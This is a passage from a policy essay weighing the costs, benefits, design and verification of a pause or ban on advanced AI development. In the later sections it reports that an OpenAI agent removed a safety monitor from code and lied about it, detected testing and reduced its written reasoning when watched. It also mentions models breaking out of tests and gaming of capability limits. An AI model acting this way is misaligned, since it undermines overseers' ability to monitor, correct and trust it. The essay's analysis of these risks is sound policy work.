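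The expected benefit of a halt is the loss multiplied by the reduction in risk. If a one-year pause reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, not much more than the 6 million lost to the delay. A common mistake is to multiply by the whole 10% risk, which gives 800 million expected deaths and makes the 6 million seem trivial.

Counting future generations would greatly lower the break-even point. If extinction also prevented 100 times as many future lives as there are people today, and those lives counted equally, reducing the risk by less than 0.001 percentage points would outweigh the 6 million deaths. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that this reasoning would have governments reduce existential risk even if that placed extreme burdens on people now alive. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already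 supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, so a democratic government doesn't need the argument about future generations.

### When a halt makes things worse

Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a careless rival has a 20% chance, with a 15% risk. The total risk is 7%. If both stop for a year and research lowers the careful developer's risk to 4%, the total falls by 0.8 points to 6.2%, which is eight times the reduction needed for the halt to break even.

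If the careful developer stops alone and the rival's chance of finishing first doubles to 40%, the total risk rises to 8.4%, so the halt does harm even if it has no other downside. On these numbers, the halt is worthwhile only if the rival's chance stays below about 26%. That chance depends on who joins the halt and whether anyone can enforce it.

A halt also fails the basic test if nobody learns anything about safety during the year, because developers would then face the same risk 12 months later. The delay would still have some value, since everyone would live for another year before any catastrophe. If a life is worth $1 million and lasts another 40 years on average, one year is worth $25,000 per person, or $200 trillion for 8 billion people. At a 1% risk of extinction, the extra year is worth $2 trillion in expectation, a quarter of the halt's $8 trillion cost. It would cover the cost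 only if the risk were at least 4%. But anyone who supports a halt for this reason should support another one every year after that, which amounts to a ban.

A delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology. If those risks come to 0.1% a year and AI would have removed them, a year's halt would have to lower the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1 to be worthwhile. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined, and to increase it if AI is less dangerous.

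### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption.

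If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of using AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so they should eventually stop using AI even if the annual risk of extinction is 1%. How soon depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years,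 with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Value of γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
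|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because more consumption adds less and less to a life that is already comfortable. Longer lives justify a large risk, because AI medicine and extinction both change how long people live. The best economic argument against a long halt is therefore that it would delay medical advances.

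These models compare using AI with never using it, so they apply more directly to a ban than to a pause. Jones acknowledges that delaying until research has made AI safer may be best. Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows for such pauses and for economic growth without advanced AI. Houlden finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people who wait still get richer.

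### How much safety is worth buying

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

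Some of that money would be wasted, so Jones has to assume how effective it would be. In his main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of that half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average was 8.1%, or about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States alone. None of these figures count the value of future generations.

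In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was zero, mainly because the risk was very low or spending barely reduced it. In the main example, the first dollar of spending is worth about three dollars. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would be worth only 60 cents, and society should spend nothing. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

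These results show that a cost of $2 trillion isn't absurd for a risk of this size, but they don't show that a halt is the best way to spend the money. If research on containment would reduce the risk by as much for $200 billion, a government should pay for the research and let development continue. A halt is justified only if it is more effective than research alone, perhaps because researchers can't keep up while the models keep changing.

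### Slowing down in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly industries should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their main example, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming. If it does, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries then using the technology are unable to give it up. The damage in each industry ranges from one to five times its output.

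Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of one, so the safest industries should adopt the technology first and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its misuse would do more damage and a short delay matters little compared with the large benefits that come later.

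The model supports a short pause much less strongly. With these numbers, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 19.2%. Because waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a slow way to learn about the risk, a one-year pause has to produce safety research or better tests to be worthwhile.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the technology equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. If people learn by using it, small experiments may work better than a halt. Their model covers adoption, not development, and measures harm in lost output, not extinction. It therefore supports keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses at first, which in the model works better than leaving the decision to companies that bear only part of the damage. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability after harm occurs works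 better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. His finding is a reason to let people learn from small accidents, but developers couldn't pay for the largest ones.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If building it succeeded, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building it immediately would raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%.

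The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's formula would give a cutoff of 33%. The 97% also assumes a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, so it doesn't apply to a pause.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls over time as researchers make progress. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify waiting, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little.

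His assumptions imply how much each extra year of delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. With 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, 2.5% of people die each year and miss the 1,400 years. If launching now carries a 20% risk, another year's delay must lower that risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But about 170,000 people actually die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population each year, because most people alive today will die much later. At that rate, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.55 points. For a short pause, assuming a constant death rate therefore makes the required reduction more than three times as large as it should be.

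Bostrom's most useful result for a legislator is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to quickly develop a system capable enough to be dangerous, then wait a few months or a few years before widespread use. He expects safety research to speed up once such a system exists, because researchers could then test it directly. A pause that came too early would use up political support before the most valuable research was possible. This advice assumes that developers can contain such a system while they study it, which is hard to take for granted after the break-ins of 2026.

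He also finds that a plan which responds to test results does better than a fixed date, because people can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. The best date also differs between people, since a dying patient has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child, who has time to wait.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best date. The paper's largest omission is future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and much less from a delay. One commenter feared that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it set aside "almost all moral and practical problems". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.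 The surgical analogy also leaves out consent, because a patient can accept the risk of an operation for himself, whereas a developer that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone.

### Extreme losses

The calculations so far use a single probability for a single disaster, but disasters come in many sizes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and that losses ten times larger are a hundred times less likely. The $1 trillion disaster adds $10 billion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion disaster adds $1 billion, and larger disasters add very little. If losses ten times larger are only five times less likely, a pattern economists call a fat tail, the $10 trillion disaster adds $20 billion, a $100 trillion disaster adds $40 billion, and the total keeps growing as larger disasters are included.

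*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how fat tails can arise from ignorance. If people know too little about a system to rule out enormous damage, they have to give extreme outcomes more weight, and new data doesn't completely remove the problem. For climate change, Weitzman found that this uncertainty could easily matter more than the choice of discount rate, which economists had debated for years.

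The same reasoning applies to AI, because there are no past extinctions to learn from. An analyst who uses only the most likely outcome will underestimate the value of a halt. But in the most extreme version of the argument, the expected loss is infinite, which would justify any precaution. It would also justify preventing any disaster that the halt itself might cause, so the argument gives no reason to choose either option. Capping the loss at the lives of everyone on Earth makes the calculation possible again, but the result then depends on the cap.

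### Precaution on both sides

Under a precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate. The principle seems clear only because people notice one danger and overlook the other.

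A strict rule against risking catastrophe would forbid training a superintelligent system, but it would also forbid a halt that might let a careless rival take the lead or leave the world without a defence against an engineered virus.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposes a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators should take unlikely disasters seriously if the expected loss is large, and may pay somewhat more than that loss to avoid them, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. When regulators can't estimate the probabilities at all, they may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They still have to consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates.

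A rule of picking the option with the least bad worst outcome would favour a halt if a halt could, at worst, slow the economy and delay cures. But if a halt could also end in extinction, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule favours neither. Regulators then have to judge, even if only roughly, which option is more likely to lead to extinction. Sunstein's insurance premium is more helpful in a close case. If a pause costs $8 trillion and its expected benefit is $7 trillion, a cautious government could reasonably pay the $1 trillion difference as insurance, but it couldn't use the same argument if the expected benefit were $500 billion.

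### The legal test of proportionality

When a government restricts people's freedom, courts in the European Union, Canada and many other places ask whether the restriction can help achieve a legitimate aim, whether something milder would work equally well, and whether the burden is greater than the benefit can justify. American courts have no general test of this kind, but legislators anywhere can ask the same questions about a halt.

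The test doesn't require certainty about the danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that its use would make human infections harder to treat. But the court said that a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. A government could therefore defend a short halt to fix containment more easily than a permanent ban, because the evidence for containment failures is more direct than the evidence for a risk of extinction.

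The break-even calculation can help with the question of burden. The table again assumes that each year of halting costs $2 trillion and 6 million lives, and that a life is worth $1 million. For the ban, it includes the costs of the first 40 years, undiscounted.

| Halt | Money | Lives that AI medicine would have saved | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | $230 billion | 690,000 | 0.012 points |
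| One-year pause | $2 trillion | 6 million | 0.1 points |
| Permanent ban | $80 trillion | 240 million | 4 points |

A six-week delay is suitable if developers have a specific problem they can fix in that time, such as a test network that gives models access to the internet, but it is too short for discovering how to control superintelligence. Even for the network problem, a delay may be unnecessary, because a regulator could forbid hacking tests on that network and let other work continue. If the flaw affected every training run, though, nothing milder than a delay would work, and even a small reduction in risk would justify the delay.

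A government proposing a one-year pause should be able to say what researchers would do with the year, such as develop better tests or build secure computing centres. It also has to explain why licensing wouldn't be enough. If regulators can recognise a dangerous model, they can refuse that model and permit the others, so a general pause would restrict more than necessary. If they can't, licensing would be less effective than a pause, and there is a good case that a pause to develop better tests is necessary.

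A permanent ban would reduce the risk most if it held. With these numbers, it is worth the cost if it removes a 10% risk, but not if the whole risk is only 0.38%. Its biggest problem is that it may be unnecessary, because a pause with strict conditions for resuming would give the same protection while the danger lasted and would let people have the benefits if researchers solved the problem. A supporter of a ban has to argue that no research could make superintelligence safe enough, or that companies would weaken or evade any conditions. A ban on superintelligence alone would also cost less than the table suggests if narrower systems could provide most of the new medicine.

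### Spotting a bad estimate

An estimate is fragile if one uncertain assumption decides the result. In Jones's first model, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from 40 years of AI growth to an immediate stop, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than that. The model's threshold of about 1.7% is more useful to a legislator than its advice on either side, because it shows that the question to investigate is whether the actual risk is above or below that level.

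The same assumption can also raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what else the model includes. Jones gave more weight to the future in the version where AI makes consumption infinite. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't reduce mortality, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved the death rate. In this model, whether caring more about the future strengthens the case for a halt depends on how much AI reduces mortality.

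Analysts can test an estimate by changing each number in turn until the conclusion reverses. Suppose an analyst claims that a one-year pause would lower the risk by 0.5 points and save a net $32 trillion. With the costs used here, the pause would cost more than it saves if the true reduction is below 0.1 points. The analyst should then give evidence that the reduction is at least that large. If the 0.5 is only a guess, the $32 trillion is no more reliable.

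Many bad estimates count a benefit on only one side. An opponent of a halt might include every life that AI medicine could save but assume that research during a pause achieves nothing. A supporter might count trillions of future people when estimating the harm of extinction but only this year's patients when estimating the harm of delay. Treating both sides alike can change the result. If a halt had a one-in-1,000 chance of permanently preventing a technology that would double the length of every future life, someone who counts future people would have to include that loss too.

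## Designing a halt and making it hold

A halt that passes the break-even test can still fail if a rival ignores it, or if researchers keep learning to do more with the chips they already have. Its success depends partly on what developers must stop, what triggers the halt, who decides, how long it lasts and what evidence ends it.

### What to stop

The computation used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about twice the threshold.

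A regulator can calculate a model's expected training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best ways to identify models for further scrutiny. But an error matters more if exceeding the threshold is a crime than if it only triggers an inspection.

The computation used in pretraining, the first stage of training, is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Developers improve models afterwards by training them further on problems or giving them longer to reason before they answer. The House version of the bill would therefore forbid companies to train, modify or fine-tune any covered system during the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. As described, this ban might also stop a developer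 from repairing the safeguards of a model already on sale, so the law would need an exemption for repairs.

A halt could instead cover particular capabilities. The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). This targets the danger more directly, but existing products may already qualify. If a single lie counts as deceiving humans, the ban would cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

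Some proposals would limit AI-run AI research because it could speed up the rest of AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers. That would make the halt cheaper, since the company would still earn money from its chips. But a regulator would have to decide how much human direction keeps research from counting as AI-run, since Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems.

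Sanders has also tried to restrict the data centres that AI development depends on. A bill he introduced in March, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would block construction until Congress passes an AI safety law. Data centres are hard to hide, but developers could keep training in existing ones or build new ones abroad. Local opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for a halt. About 33 restrictive measures passed in the November elections, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes them mainly to worries about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

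### When to start

Sanders and Casar want to halt advanced AI development immediately. Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, also wants an immediate pause, lasting until alignment and security are much better (thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). An immediate halt doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning sign in time. If the danger is still years away, however, a halt now may come too early for the most useful safety research, as Bostrom warned.

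Others would prepare now and stop only if necessary. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take the request seriously and favour preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. For example, a government could develop ways to inspect data centres without yet forbidding any training.

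felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, wants developers to move slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work is most valuable, under limits that officials can adjust as evidence arrives. This requires knowing roughly where the range begins. An incident, such as a model breaking out of a test, is easier to recognise, and several incidents in 2026 would have qualified. But if reporting a break-in could shut down the whole industry, companies would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

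### A trigger based on insurance

The argument about uncompensable harm leads most directly to a financial trigger. No developer could train or release a more capable model without insurance for a stated loss. The amount of insurance required would determine whether this rule amounted to a halt.

| Cover the law requires | Who could provide it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Insurers today, on Kalinich's estimate | No halt, if insurers accept the developer |
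| $20 billion | Perhaps a mature insurance market, on Trout's estimate | A pause until that market exists |
| $1 trillion | Only a government or a very large pool of companies | A halt unless one of them agrees to pay |
| The loss from human extinction | Nobody | A permanent ban |

These effects assume that a developer's own money doesn't count toward the requirement. If it did, Anthropic could meet a $200 billion requirement from its $230 billion in cash, while a small, careful competitor might not be able to meet one of $20 billion. Whether a company had to stop would then depend on its wealth rather than on how dangerous it was.

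A halt of this kind could also end for the wrong reason. Insurers might accumulate enough capital to provide the cover even though the models were no safer. Congress could also end the halt by promising to pay the losses itself, much as it did for nuclear power in 1957. Insurers' refusal to cover a model is a good reason to examine it more closely, because they would lose money by underestimating the danger. But their agreement to cover a limited loss is poor evidence that a larger catastrophe won't happen. A legislator who wants to stop a risk of extinction should forbid the activity openly.

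### Who decides, and for how long

A company can halt its own development fastest because it needs nobody's permission, but it can resume just as easily. Developers could also agree on a joint limit, though they might need an exemption from competition law because they would be competitors agreeing to hold back products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in September that voluntary commitments might have to become mandatory standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could help run (Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

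Giving the decision to a government creates other problems. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei's plan for legislation has no safeguard against the officials who would control the off switch. He also expects big developers with large legal teams to write the rules in their own favour (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). This second problem would be even worse for a limit that developers negotiated among themselves.

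A condition for resuming fits the purpose of a halt better than a fixed end date because nobody can schedule a research breakthrough, although a date is easy to understand. Legislators also have to choose what happens if nobody can agree on whether to lift the halt. A halt that expires unless Congress renews it will end if Congress deadlocks, while one that continues until an agency lifts it can become a ban if the agency deadlocks.

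According to The Standard, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until the new federal department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who favoured weak rules. The department would still have to approve advanced systems before deployment, but the length of the pause wouldn't depend directly on whether anyone had learned to make AI safer.

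### What evidence should end it

A better condition would be a result that outsiders can check. For example, auditors could plant 300 sabotage attempts in a model's ordinary work. If the company's monitoring software caught all of them, the auditors could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of such attempts. But this would hold only for the kinds of sabotage they had thought of, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the test.

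OpenAI's Astra shows how hard it is to establish whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time when it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

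Pachocki proposed a common measure on November 22. Log-perplexity, *L*, measures how badly a model predicts text:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *n* tokens. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. A newer model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in the range that worries him.

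Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that he doesn't propose that range as the limit. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a safety milestone they must reach before crossing it. One possible milestone is a replacement for the software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

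Comparing companies' scores would take some care. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. For example, two models might predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the page into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their scores are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second company would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it was easy.

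A harder weakness to fix is that reasoning and later training can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on the post, thinks a developer could also deliberately raise a model's perplexity while losing very little useful ability. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, but he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is inadequate. He would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a pause with honest conditions for resuming could last many years, and its supporters should tell voters so.

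### Five proposals compared

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company that July.

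The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. Those conditions make the prohibition a pause. The statement doesn't say who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a pause and a ban. Sources give different dates for it because the sponsors announced the bill before introducing it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives September 3, but that day's press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as "forthcoming". Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both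 bills remain in committee.

The definition of superintelligence changed. Sanders and Casar's early September summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Some people would say that today's best models already match humans across a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might have banned existing products. The later wording would apparently permit a system that only matched human experts in every field, unless it could also destroy or disempower humanity.

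Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from working in the industry for 10 years. Courts could dissolve an offending company, and the government could seize related intellectual property and other assets. Dissolution can't take more from a company than it has, so it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. But prison threatens the managers personally, however little money the company has.

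*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes furthest. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². It would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

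| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, or governments if they refuse | At least six months pass |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced development | A new federal department | The pause ends when the department and its rules are ready, but the ban has no end |
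| Pachocki's common limits | Models beyond an agreed level | Developers together | A safety milestone |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member countries | Members judge that development can proceed safely |

### Could inspectors verify it?

Computing power is the most practical thing to inspect. Large collections of AI chips are detectable, officials can count the chips and deny people access to them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

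How many chips an inspector would have to find depends on how long a secret training run lasts. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a month, 1,000 chips over nine months, and 100 chips about eight years. With cooling, 10,000 chips draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes, which would be difficult to hide from an electricity company. A thousand chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than some ordinary factories. Newer chips are several times faster, so a secret project would need fewer of them.

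Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip to a registered data centre. The Chip Security Act, a bill that thezvi says Amodei supports, would require location checks on exported chips. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless the owner renews a licence. Or they could build chips that exchange data quickly only within a small group, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them for one training run. The chips already in use don't have these features, so inspectors would have to monitor them or governments would have to replace them.

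Inspectors would also need to know what the chips at a registered data centre were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat the training for a random sample of these intervals and check that they got the same result. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 chosen at random would expose the fraud 95% of the time.

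None of this would reveal a training run on chips that inspectors didn't know about. Suppose the world has 10 million powerful AI chips and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. The other 10,000 could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month. The draft treaty tries to close this gap by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hidden group of 1,000 could reach it in a month.

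Chip designs may also change faster than the inspectors' methods. Inspectors can estimate how many AI chips exist by counting shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which most of them need. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* warns that this count is nearly useless for newer designs that keep their data in memory on the processor itself. Developers are also learning to spread training over distant sites, and a company could disguise some later training as ordinary work for customers. Research that needs only small experiments would be even harder for inspectors to find.

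Secret government projects are probably the hardest to detect. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a hidden weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An AI agreement could make hidden projects easier to detect by requiring inspections and protecting informants. Some AI company staff might be willing to inform. The Los Angeles Times reports that current employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. But a military laboratory could choose loyal staff who would be less likely to inform.

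### Progress during a pause

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the results of a 10²⁵-operation run with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations two years later, so officials would have to cut the threshold by seven-eighths to keep the same models out of reach. The secretary of the new department in the Sanders and Casar bill would adjust the threshold annually, but would be under pressure to raise it as chips became cheaper.

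Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers could no longer test ideas at full scale, but any discoveries they made would be ready to use when it ended. If algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient in a year and the stock of chips doubled, the first new training run could have almost six times the effective compute of the last one before the halt. This build-up is called an overhang, and it is why felipecalerof wants to avoid a sudden stop and restart.

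Stein-Perlman would cap the computing power companies can use for AI research as well as training, which would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. The draft treaty would ban much of that research outright. Such a ban would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish, which would be a serious intrusion even if most of them obeyed. A researcher could also still take an idea to a country outside the treaty.

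### Rivalry with China

Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by all American developers would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it.

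That calculation probably overstates how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, because they can learn from new American models only while American companies keep releasing them. Catching up is also easier than moving ahead. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and worries less that China would go on to push the frontier much further. On this view, the United States could accept the risk of a short pause, though a long one would still depend on China's restraint.

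An agreement to halt would be easier to keep if both governments thought superintelligence would escape everyone's control. Each would then prefer to stop if the other did, and inspections would mainly reassure them. If either government thought whoever built it first would rule the world, it would have a reason to cheat even while the other complied, and inspectors would have to catch it before it finished. A government that had to hide 1,000 chips for nine months could do so between annual inspections. Quarterly inspections would give inspectors about three chances to find the chips, and if each had a 50% chance of success, they would catch the government nearly 90% of the time.

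President Trump's public statements fit the second belief better. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could build some trust, but it doesn't commit either country to stop anything.

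Sanders and Casar would have the new department work with diplomats on an international ban, with export controls as another means of pressure. An American law passed before a treaty would give negotiators something concrete to offer. But if the law were unconditional, China could benefit from American restraint without giving anything in return. Congress could reduce that problem by imposing a short pause at once and extending it only if China accepted inspections.

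### What happened when people paused

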